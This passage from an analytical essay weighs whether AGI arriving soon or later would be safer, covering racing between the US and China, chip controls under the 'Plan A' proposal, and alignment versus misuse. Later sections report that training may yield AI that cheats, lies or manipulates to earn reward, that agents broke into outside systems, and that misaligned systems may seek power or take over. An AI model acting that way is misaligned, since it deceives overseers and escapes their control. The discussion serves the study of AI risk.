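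If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is *p*, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For illustration, a yearly risk of 0.2% adds up to about 2% over ten years and 4% over twenty, while a yearly risk of 1% adds up to about 10% and 18%. Suppose that creating AGI early would carry a 30% chance of catastrophe, and that safely created AGI would end the yearly risk. At a yearly risk of 1%, waiting ten years would lower the total chance of catastrophe only if it reduced the 30% to less than about 23%.

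In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) lists a version of this argument among the usual objections to slowing AI down: advanced AI might reduce other threats to humanity so much that it would lower the total danger. That requires AGI to strengthen defence more than attack, which is uncertain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear that AI will make nuclear war more likely. It could locate hidden submarines and missiles, so that a first strike might succeed, and it could leave commanders less time to decide. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI, argue that biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. If AGI raised these risks for some years before it lowered them, waiting would do less harm than the formula implies.

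Some of the drawbacks of waiting have nothing to do with bad actors. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) favors faster progress mainly because he expects it to bring better medicine and greater prosperity to billions of people alive today. If he is right, many people would die waiting for treatments, even if the people controlling AGI in 2040 were no worse than those who would have controlled it in 2029.

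### Stockpiled computing power

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman gave a different reason to start early. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was a short timeline with a slow takeoff. He argued that an early start would make coordination easier and leave less of a "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that developers could suddenly put to much better use.

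Suppose AGI needs one missing idea, and companies build ten times as many chips while they look for it. Whoever finds the idea could then run ten times as many copies at once, or immediately train a much larger system. That jump could leave one developer far ahead of the rest. If someone had found the idea earlier, progress would have waited for new chips, and governments would have had more time to react.

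*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a post by two writers outside OpenAI, develops the argument. The writers concede that a long timeline with a slow takeoff would be better still, because it would give people more time before and during takeoff. But they think a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes early. When the post was written, the leading developers were few, Western and mostly willing to admit the dangers, so they might agree to slow down together. Later there might be more developers, including Chinese companies and groups that had split off from existing ones. The writers also value time during takeoff more than time before it, because researchers could test their methods on powerful systems and governments usually regulate what already exists. They present this as the best case they could make for OpenAI's view, and neither fully accepts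 it.

One commenter objected that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, so a company that hurries may get the short timeline without the slow takeoff. Another pointed out that chip production relies on a fragile supply chain across several countries, so governments could slow it too. In that case, a delay in AI research would not have to create a stockpile of chips.

OpenAI's conduct also undermined the argument. In 2024, *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* criticised Altman for seeking a large expansion of chip production while warning about a surplus of computing power. A later comment by its author noted that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion of computing deals in 2025 alone. Altman could reply that chips in constant use are not an idle stockpile, but a company could move them from serving customers to automated AI research as soon as AI became good enough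 to do that research.

Altman now talks more about slowing down. In September 2026 he supported "pacing" AI development and accepted that it would have a downside (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). He added that pacing did not mean stopping, and he warned against concentrating AI power in a few hands (Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). In November he told an interviewer that it would be "very bad" if companies treated the next four years like the last four (Business Today, *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*). At the end of the month he called for limits on how far superintelligence can exceed human abilities, with the limits rising as safety measures improve (Landymore, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, 2026).

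This is less of a reversal than it may seem. Under the 2023 statement, AGI developers were already expected to slow down together at critical moments. Altman planned to hurry at first and slow down near the end, which he now thinks is close. But the supply of chips is already huge and still growing, so the world has lost much of the safety that hurrying was supposed to provide.

### Would Chinese AGI be worse?

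People who fear that China will catch up assume that AGI would be worse in China's hands than in those of the United States. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* warns more generally that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could do grievous harm.

The best reasons for this view are about institutions. American courts, newspapers, opposition parties and voters can expose an abuse of AGI or remove the person responsible. The Chinese Communist Party controls China's courts and press, and nobody can vote it out. Its mass surveillance and detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang show that it is willing to use the tools it already has for repression. Censorship would also make it harder for the rest of the world to learn about a dangerous accident in a Chinese laboratory. Open debate about AI takeover has been much more prominent in the United States than in China, although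 Chinese researchers also work on AI safety and China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023.

Others doubt the difference is so large. American companies keep much of their research secret too. Some expect Beijing to share the wealth from AGI more evenly than Washington would, although Xi Jinping has spoken against generous welfare states. Grace suggests that any humans advised by vast intelligence would have a similar chance of creating a good future. She says her friends reply that a foreign government might be more foolish, and might permanently lock in a badly considered version of its values before learning better.

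The institutional argument is the stronger one because it does not require Americans to be kinder people. But it depends on American institutions still working when AGI arrives, and in the coup scenarios a president or company head would try to get around those institutions. Barnett and Scher consider a US government project that races to control AI worldwide. They rate its risk of misuse by outsiders as low, but its risks of war, loss of control and lasting authoritarian rule as high.

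Few decisions would give AGI to one country and deny it to the other. A delay in the United States would more often shorten its lead over China, for example from nine months to three. In a fast takeoff, those six months could decide which country dominates the other.

### The case for racing and the case against it

People who expect a worse rival to catch up often conclude that their own side should race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as making speed the main goal of AI policy to reach AGI first. The case for it rests on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, it gives its holder a decisive strategic advantage, a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and the rival is racing or will race. If all four are true, holding back seems to give the rival that advantage.

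Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that winning the race would not remove most of the dangers, even for the winner. Alignment research might stop AI systems from taking power against their owners' wishes. But it would not stop a malevolent owner from misusing them, a frightened rival from starting a war before AGI was finished, or competing companies and governments from gradually handing their decisions over to AI. Racing also takes away the time people need to make laws and agreements against these dangers.

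Racing also makes safety research less useful. A test that shows a system is dangerous helps only if the developer is willing to stop. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks because its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. Outside testers later told the company they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Each week of delay gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to be the first to slow down.

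Winning the AI race may also gain a country less than supporters of racing think. A small lead might not let it dominate a rival that has nuclear weapons and slightly weaker AI. A country that was falling behind could steal the leader's models, or sabotage or bomb its data centres.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the disagreement as a game between two countries, A and B. Grace uses similar games. The table gives A's payoffs, which can be compared only within a row.

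| Version of the game | Neither races | Only A races | Only B races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view that favours racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Grace, with a 50% chance of catastrophe | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

In the top row, A does better by racing whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both race and each gets 2 instead of the 3 they would get if both held back. The revision lowers the payoff when both race, because of the added dangers, and the payoff from racing alone, because a decisive advantage is uncertain. A then gains nothing by racing if B holds back but still does better by racing if B races, so on these numbers racing is never the worse choice.

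The argument against racing therefore also depends on A being able to influence what B does. If A races, B is more likely to conclude that it must race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought in 2025 that no true race had begun. They pointed to modest government investment and to research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no good evidence that China was racing to AGI. They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

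Countries might also hold rivals back by threatening sabotage. Under one proposal, known as mutual assured AI malfunction, each country would sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider this at best a temporary solution, because dangerous projects would eventually stop needing large data centres that an enemy could attack. A country could also launch a missile strike because it was wrong about what a data centre was doing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer agreements that each side can check and enforce.

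Grace responds more directly to the claim that worse people will build AGI if the good ones stop. She argues that winning is worth little if the winner cannot control what it has built. In her game between two countries, a country loses one unit by building. If there is no catastrophe, a country that builds alone takes ten units from the other. If there is a catastrophe, each country loses ten units. When the chance of catastrophe is 50%, each country does best to build if the other builds and hold back if the other holds back.

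On Grace's payoffs, a country should always build if the chance of catastrophe is below 45%, never build if it is above 90%, and copy its rival in between. She says she chose the numbers for simplicity. Human extinction would be far more than ten times as bad as the expense of a research project. If catastrophe is counted as a loss of 100 units instead of ten, building alone stops being worthwhile once the chance reaches about 8%. Building when a rival builds is still worthwhile up to 90%, because in the game a second builder adds no danger. If two hurried projects are more dangerous than one, that limit is lower too.

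Governments and companies may race even when it is against their interests. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) compares them to cities that each hurry to drag a large wooden horse through their gates before their enemies can get one, although the other cities' hurrying is not evidence that the horses contain anything valuable.

In 2022 she also built a spreadsheet model in which a country divides its effort between safety and speed. In one example, unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival puts everything into speed and is somewhat more likely to create a bad future if it wins. The country still does best by putting all its effort into safety, even though it will then certainly lose, because half of its safety work also protects the rival's system and a safe victory for the rival is better than an unsafe victory of its own. This assumes that a rival that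 does no safety work of its own would still use someone else's, but it might refuse if that slowed it down.

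## The hope that AI will prove harder to build, and the plan to slow it down

AGI could arrive later because it turns out to be harder to build than its developers expect, or because the governments that control the supply of chips agree to build it slowly. The first possibility appeals to people who distrust today's company heads and presidents, since an agreement would depend on some of those leaders. In both cases, the hope is that AGI after 2036 would be safer than AGI by 2031.

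### Why some researchers expect a long wait

In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute blamed four fallacies for the repeated cycles of confidence and disappointment that AI researchers had gone through since the 1950s. Researchers treat success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence, which is like thinking that a monkey climbing a tree has made progress towards the moon. They expect tasks that are easy for people to be easy for machines. They describe programs with words like "understand", and name tests after abilities that the tests barely measure. And they assume that intelligence doesn't require a body, emotions or a social life.

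The first of these criticisms has become much less convincing. In 2021 a program that played Go could do little else, but a single language model can now write software, prove theorems and break into computer networks.

Her warning about tests has held up better. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best AI system solved about 5% of them in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected set in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar games, the best score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. But the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 99.9% on the same day when it used software that managed its working memory in a way OpenAI had designed.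 Because the surrounding software affects the score this much, the test is an uncertain measure of general ability.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a product, and changing laws, habits and organisations so that people can rely on it. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and working methods. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread just as slowly, with people remaining in control of it. Later in 2025 they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who had worked on the AI 2027 scenario. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that a very strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, but they still doubted that this would happen.

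Productivity studies support this hope so far. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of large firms were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%.

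However, slow adoption would do little to restrain the first holders of AGI. A company head or president who wanted to use it for a coup would not have to wait for insurers and hospitals to reorganise around it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more reassuring about harms that require widespread adoption, such as the misuse of an army that has replaced most of its soldiers with robots.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models are the wrong kind of system. One of his arguments is that errors accumulate. If a system has a chance *e* of making a fatal mistake at each step, its chance of getting through *n* steps is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With a 0.1% chance of error per step, it would complete 1,000 steps about 37% of the time and 5,000 steps less than 1% of the time. But this calculation assumes that the system cannot notice and repair its mistakes.

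Measurements of long tasks suggest that it often can. METR estimates the length of the tasks an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That length was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that it cannot measure reliably beyond 16 hours with its current tasks, which are mostly in software. LeCun's other main argument is that text is a poor source of knowledge about the physical world, and success at programming is only weak evidence against it.

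Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbolic reasoning. Progress since then has been much faster than that title suggests. But many of the strongest systems now write and run ordinary programs to check their work, which is at least a step towards the hybrid he recommended.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, is a milder sceptic. In 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away, or roughly 2035. He had worked on self-driving cars, where going from 90% to 99% reliability took about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. A system that people can leave unsupervised could therefore arrive years after an impressive demonstration.

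The evidence on automated research fits this picture fairly well. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI claimed to have an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people still had to step in during more than half of its successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Anthropic says its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, although Claude models also produced the ratings behind these figures. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

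Two cases are a very small sample, and nobody knows how long humans will remain better than AI at research judgement. Still, the year's evidence counts much more against the view that progress would stall than against the view that the final steps to AGI will be slow. AGI could still be a decade away, but that would require an obstacle that recent progress has not already overcome.

### Hoping is not forecasting

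Wanting AGI to be hard to build, even for excellent reasons, is not evidence that it is. The character of the people who run AI companies does not affect whether language models can learn to do research. Someone who fears those people should therefore base their forecast on the technical evidence, even if it leads to the forecast they least want.

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that many people make this mistake. He thinks those who mainly fear governments choose to disbelieve in superintelligence because believing in it would make government controls harder to reject. He gives little evidence for this, and company heads can equally be suspected of believing what suits them, since they can raise more money if investors think AGI is close.

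Mowshowitz quotes Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, as saying that he would side with the critics of a slowdown if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to its supporters if confident that superintelligence was coming in 2030. Buterin has no idea which is true. This uncertainty is a good reason to prepare for AGI to arrive early while hoping it arrives late, since a country that relies on that hope will have no rules in place if AGI comes in 2029.

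### The kind of difficulty matters

AGI could be hard to build because it needs enormous computing power, because researchers lack one essential idea, or because every improvement takes a lot of work. Any of these would delay it, but who ends up with it would depend on the reason.

If AGI needs enormous computing power, only a few companies and states will be able to build it. Their data centres will be easy to find, and a government will know whom to regulate. A terrorist could neither train such a system nor run many copies of a stolen one. But whoever could afford it would have little competition, so a company head or president could more easily get exclusive access to the strongest AI. The barrier to building AGI also tends to fall as computing gets cheaper.

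The danger would be greater if AGI were held up by a missing idea. Once someone found the idea, AGI could arrive almost at once, because the chips would already be stockpiled. The discoverer might be a small group that no government was watching, and an idea is much easier to copy than a data centre. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their models on it. LeCun and Marcus both think current systems lack something fundamental. If they are right, AGI may well come later, but it could arrive suddenly, and it could be hard to predict who would have it first.

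How likely this is depends on how much someone can achieve with a good idea but few chips. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of its slowdown plan expects someone to publish an algorithm efficient enough to build superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power, so a small laboratory would have little chance. Neither gave a calculation, but the second view fits the recent history of language models better.

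If every step is hard, takeoff should be slower. Suppose AI does all AI research and each doubling of its ability doubles the speed of that research. The next doubling will still take longer than the last if it requires more than twice as much research. If the first doubling takes a year and each requires *d* times as much research as the one before, the *n*th takes (*d* ÷ 2)ⁿ⁻¹ years. Five doublings take about three years if *d* = 1.5, with each shorter than the last, but about 13 years if *d* = 3, with each longer than the last.

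In a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, Ramez Naam argues that AI shows steeply diminishing returns, which would make runaway software improvement unlikely. If he is right, rivals would have time to catch up with the first AGI developer, and courts and legislatures would see several weaker systems before a decisive one. People who fear bad actors should hope for this kind of difficulty. AGI arriving late would not by itself show that returns were diminishing, because a single obstacle could delay it until 2040 without slowing later progress.

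Attackers would also have longer to use powerful systems that fall short of AGI. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes two futures in which AI progress plateaus. In one, slower and more decentralised development brings resilience and wide access. In the other, open systems get out of control and people use them for cyberattacks that destroy public trust.

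### How Plan A would enforce a delay

Governments could slow the development of AGI, though nobody can choose how hard it will be to build. The most detailed proposal is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026). In its scenario, the United States makes good decisions, China follows its own interests, and the two countries agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Without an agreement, it would arrive in 2030. Kokotajlo and his co-authors call the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. An 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5–20%.

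The plan relies on controlling AI chips, which only a few companies can design and only a few factories can make. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) how the two governments would use this.

1. The factories sell AI chips only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries check the sales.
2. The governments trace existing chips through customer records and look for large data centres, which use too much electricity to hide easily. The authors expect them to find about 98.5% of all chips.
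3. The owners move these chips to licensed data centres, where each country can monitor what the other is doing. The monitoring equipment does not exist yet, but Alexander thinks engineers could have it ready in one to two years.
4. The two countries set a limit on how capable AI may become and raise it together.

In the early 2030s, companies train better systems under this rising limit. They stop in the middle of the decade, when the systems are about as capable as the best human experts. Researchers then use vast numbers of these systems to work on alignment, while guards, monitoring software and restricted network connections keep the systems inside their data centres. Plan A would therefore allow AGI, as this debate usually defines it, by about 2035 rather than delay it until 2040, and would try to keep it from turning into superintelligence for several more years.

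A country could still cheat with chips that inspectors missed. The AI Futures Project assumes that a secret Chinese project might have the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At the start of 2029 the world would have about 200 million, with about half of them doing AI research, so the secret project would have about one two-hundredth of the world's research computing. The AI Futures Project estimates that the secret project would need more than ten years to reach superintelligence. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that this is substantially uncertain and that team members had different intuitions about secret projects.

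The agreement might also collapse. By then both countries would have many more chips than in 2030, so a new race would go faster than the one they had stopped. To prevent this, the United States would build new data centres in places such as Mongolia, and China would build some in Canada. Each could then destroy the other's new chips without attacking its homeland. The plan's name for this is mutually assured compute destruction.

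Alexander gives several reasons not to delay much longer than a decade. Arms agreements often fail, and by his account the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A secret project gets closer to success every year. Eventually a university might be able to train dangerous AI on its own computers, and inspectors could not find every such machine. If the delay is deliberate, these are reasons to think that AGI more than 30 years from now would be harder to control than AGI in 10 to 20 years. They are much weaker if AGI is late because nobody knows how to build it.

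### How the plan spreads power

A slowdown would be a poor defence against bad actors if it left one president or company with the only powerful AI. Plan A tries to prevent this with what it calls total research transparency. AI companies would have to publish how they train their systems, including their algorithms, but could keep their customers' conversations private. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look*, that they should reveal "everything but the model weights", the trained parameters needed to run a system.

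Publication would let slower companies catch up. It would make it harder for a chief executive to give a system secret loyalties, because outsiders could inspect the training method. It would also reduce the reward for finding new algorithms, since competitors could use them immediately. The authors want that reward to be smaller because a government can switch off a data centre but cannot make people forget an idea.

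Plan A would still ban open-weight frontier models. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project explains that attackers can remove a finished model's safeguards with much less computing than they would need to train a new model from published instructions. The plan therefore gives the public a lot of knowledge about frontier AI, but not unrestricted copies of the models.

Ordinary people would also get a share of the wealth. In the scenario, the United States pays each citizen $25,000 a year in 2033 and $1.6 million a year by 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. These sums depend on an economy that roughly doubles every year, which is among the least plausible parts of the scenario. The plan is meant to protect people from those in power, but only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036 or 2037, so most would depend on a payment that politicians could reduce.

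In the scenario, governments hand AI control of nuclear weapons and other instruments of force in 2040 if researchers are certain it is aligned. Elected leaders still make policy, but the AI refuses to help anyone stage a coup. This final protection against bad actors works only if alignment has succeeded. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo puts the chance of a total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the world adopts the plan.

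Spreading frontier AI among more companies carries a risk. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that if the deal broke down, dozens of laboratories might be able to create superintelligence, where previously only Anthropic or another leader could have. The Project's main answer is that each side could destroy the other's newest data centres. That might stop national projects, but smaller groups would still have the published methods.

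### Who could abuse the controls

The governments that run the inspections could become the bad actors. Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, argues that Plan A would give states the tools they need for repression, including devices that monitor data-centre networks and the ability to shut down 90% of the computing used for training. Inspectors would look for violations of the deal, he says, but nobody would be responsible for stopping governments from misusing these powers. Naam likewise calls the proposals "profoundly authoritarian" despite their good intentions, and thinks they violate the spirit of the US Constitution's protections of speech and privacy.

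*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that the US government can already see what happens in American data centres if it wants to. The president can use the Defense Production Act to direct a company's work, or export controls to block its products. Under Plan A, foreign governments and the public would see much of what only the White House can see today.

This answers only part of the objection. A president who used those emergency powers against a company today would face a political fight and perhaps a defeat in court. Permanent monitoring equipment and a licensing agency would make the same interference routine. The president could withhold chips from a company that opposed him, and publishing its training methods would not protect it.

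But Plan A would make the most dangerous kind of coup harder, because foreign inspectors would be able to notice if a president built a system far stronger than anyone else's. If the alternative is a race that ends in 2030 with only the White House and one or two companies controlling superintelligence, even a rather abusive inspection system could be less dangerous. The new powers would be much harder to justify if superintelligence is decades away.

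The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn raises a related problem in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* The two governments might begin with Plan A and then replace it with something more authoritarian, for example by recording everything people ask AI systems to do. One of the plan's authors replied that governments could do this under any plan, and that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban on open-weight models and with much more unrecorded AI use. Those concessions would be valuable because they remove two of the controls a government could most easily turn against its citizens.

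In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander rejects comparisons between chip controls and a global surveillance state. He writes that the controls are meant to let the United States and China know where the chips are. Tracking industrial chips is indeed much less intrusive than watching people. The devices that monitor data centres deserve more suspicion, because the centres may also process private conversations.

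### Would the two governments agree?

The AI Futures Project expects China to accept the deal because it is losing the race and would prefer a tie. A commenter on the project's announcement pointed out that this treats China as a single person. Xi Jinping and his circle would have to sign a deal that made ordinary Chinese people far richer but reduced the leadership's power over them. A second commenter answered that China's leaders might lose power altogether, or be killed, if they lost the race to superintelligence. That is a strong incentive only if they think superintelligence is close and the United States would win. The second commenter conceded that Beijing does not yet act as if it believes this.

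In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman notes that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands also have their own interests and bargaining power. Canada and Mongolia would have to accept data centres that a foreign power was entitled to destroy. He also doubts that making data centres vulnerable would make the deal stable, because an attack on machines that run much of a country's economy, even machines located abroad, could start the war the deal was meant to prevent.

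Some critics would go further than Plan A. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks the plan would not work as written, but that trying it might produce evidence alarming enough to make governments stop AI development altogether. A commenter on the announcement proposed that governments also destroy advanced chip factories and the machines used to equip them. He estimated that rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years, so breaking the agreement would not immediately restart the race. One of Plan A's authors said that this might be as good as Plan A or better. But a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter much more if everyone else had given up their chips.

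None of these versions deals well with the possibility that AGI depends on an idea nobody has found yet. Plan A slows AI by controlling chips, so an algorithm that needed few chips could defeat it, and its transparency rules might help spread that algorithm. The commenter who expects such a discovery would restrict what AI researchers may publish or tell one another. One of the plan's authors replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the dangers. Another participant objected that the United States and China might each run the new algorithm in secret anyway. Plan A is a much better defence if building AGI still takes vast computing power than if LeCun or Marcus is right about what is missing.

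The plan would also do a lot of harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology. One Astral Codex Ten reader feared that it would delay useful inventions for no reason. Buterin suggests that the two sides agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25% or a pandemic far worse than usual. People who expect normal technology could accept this because they think the events will never happen. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the agreement, because AI companies have already passed many milestones that people once regarded as obvious warning signs.

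Governments could start with measures that are worth having whether AGI comes soon or late. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favours steps that have little downside even if AI never automates AI research, including more openness about that research and better technology for checking compliance with international agreements. It also warns against creating regulators that a small group of companies could use to concentrate power. These measures would not delay superintelligence by ten years, but they would give governments some of the tools needed to attempt a slowdown if AGI came in 2029, and governments would have given up very little if it came in 2040.

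## The view that control of AI matters more than who holds it

The fears about early and late arrival both concern who would hold AGI, such as company heads, presidents, dictators or terrorists. Many alignment researchers think these fears overlook an earlier problem, which is that nobody yet knows how to make AGI do what its holder wants. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo imagined a future in which about ten AI systems, each running in huge numbers of copies, decide almost everything. He said that right now nobody gets to choose what those systems would value, because alignment is unsolved.

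If control of AI matters more than who holds it, early AGI would be dangerous mainly because researchers would have too little time to learn how to control it. AGI between 2036 and 2046 would then be safer than AGI by 2031 if researchers used the extra years well, even if the people in charge were no better.

### Dr. Evil and Dr. Amoral

Scott Alexander weighed the two fears against each other in his Slate Star Codex essay *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). OpenAI had just announced that it would give its AI away, so that no company or person could monopolise it. The journalist Steven Levy asked the founders whether this would empower Dr. Evil. Sam Altman replied that most people are good, and that their many AI systems would stop the occasional bad actor.

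Alexander thought that if Dr. Evil used a superintelligent AI, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because it would mean that somebody had controlled the first superintelligence, which was more than he expected. He worried about Dr. Amoral, who means no harm but wants to finish first and skips the safety tests. Dr. Good, who spends years testing his system, would lose any fair race against him. If Dr. Good also publishes his designs, Dr. Amoral can copy them and switch the system on. Alexander compared publishing the designs to sending every household instructions for a home-made nuclear bomb so that no country has a monopoly. In his comparison, the most common mistake in building the bomb destroys a hemisphere.

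He accepted that open AI would make sense if progress were slow and control were easy. He also conceded that Dr. Evil would be a real danger if an AI system could overtake the US military very quickly and still behave as its owner wished, but wrote that in that case nobody should be giving Dr. Evil their research. He was fairly relaxed about a company taking over the world. He would prefer constitutional government to rule by Google's Larry Page, but did not think the difference was comparable to human extinction.

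A direct reply, *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, rejects the assumption of a fast takeoff. It argues that human-level AI will need computing resources that few institutions have, and that a system can only gain knowledge as fast as it can interact with the world. It concludes that governments could find and stop a secret project, whether the person running it was evil or merely amoral. Krakovna (2016) reported in *Clopen AI* that AI safety researchers still disagreed about openness. Krakovna also thought many people were right to fear concentrating the power to create AGI.

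Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI came close to Alexander's position in a message that Willison (2024) quotes. He wrote that if takeoff is fast and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware. He wanted OpenAI to share less of its science as it got closer to building AI, but thought openness helped recruitment in the meantime.

Under Alexander's argument, it still matters who holds AGI, since Dr. Amoral would be a holder too, but the holder's patience matters more than their kindness. A well-meaning company head in a hurry could be more dangerous than a selfish one who waits for the test results.

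### Christiano's estimate

Christiano gave a detailed version of this view in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In the takeover he describes, Donald Trump would have no more chance of stopping the AI systems than a private citizen has of stopping the US military.

His estimate of roughly 50% applies if people build AI as fast as they can, and he hopes they will be more careful. He gives no figure for a world with realistic policies, but says the risk remains exceptionally high. He says that no quantitative model or comparable past event supports a particular number, so any figure is a personal opinion.

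Christiano bases his concern on how companies train AI. Developers reward a system for high scores, so they may get one that pursues high scores and will cheat, lie or manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the system sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the 2026 incidents in which AI agents got into outside systems followed much of the course an attempted takeover would take.

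According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, Christiano also expects reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method he helped invent, to break down at some point as systems become more capable. His research centre is working on an alternative, but he puts its chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%. Extra years would improve researchers' chances of solving alignment, but they might still fail.

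Christiano also sees no evidence that AI progress will slow by itself in the next four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). In an interview summarised in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless developers slow down. He puts the risk of losing control in that year nearer 10% than 1%, and well above 10% if developers take no precautions that would slow them significantly.

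Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now and improve their security, so that they can stop later if they need to. If a company paused because its newest model was dangerous and someone then stole that model, the company would be racing against the thief. Mowshowitz adds that the thief would be even less able than the company to proceed safely. So even someone who fears only a takeover by AI has a reason to keep other people from getting it.

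Whether a misaligned system would try to take over is disputed. The usual argument is that power and resources help with almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goals would probably seek them. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) discuss Sharadin's objection that extreme power often serves a goal no better than moderate power, and that overpowering humanity has drawbacks as well as benefits. They reply that the drawbacks would be small for a far more capable system, and that a system whose goal has no natural limit would always benefit from more power. They consider the case for expecting a takeover credible but not established.

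### How alignment could help a bad actor

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, who also argued against racing to AGI, agree that misalignment could be catastrophic but argue that solving it could make misuse easier. By AGI they mean a system much better than humans at every kind of intellectual work, a higher standard than most forecasts use. If such a system could overpower humanity for its own purposes, a person who controlled it could use it to do the same.

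They examine two groups of alignment techniques. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative answers from a model. A second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and developers use its scores to train the first. Constitutional AI is similar, except that a language model supplies the feedback. Both usually aim to make a model helpful, honest and harmless, where harmless means declining dangerous requests even if the user insists.

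The other technique, representation engineering, changes a model's internal activity while it runs. Researchers train a separate program to recognise the pattern of activity that goes with a trait such as honesty. They then insert that pattern to make the model more honest. Someone could also reverse the method to make a model more deceptive or more inclined to seek power.

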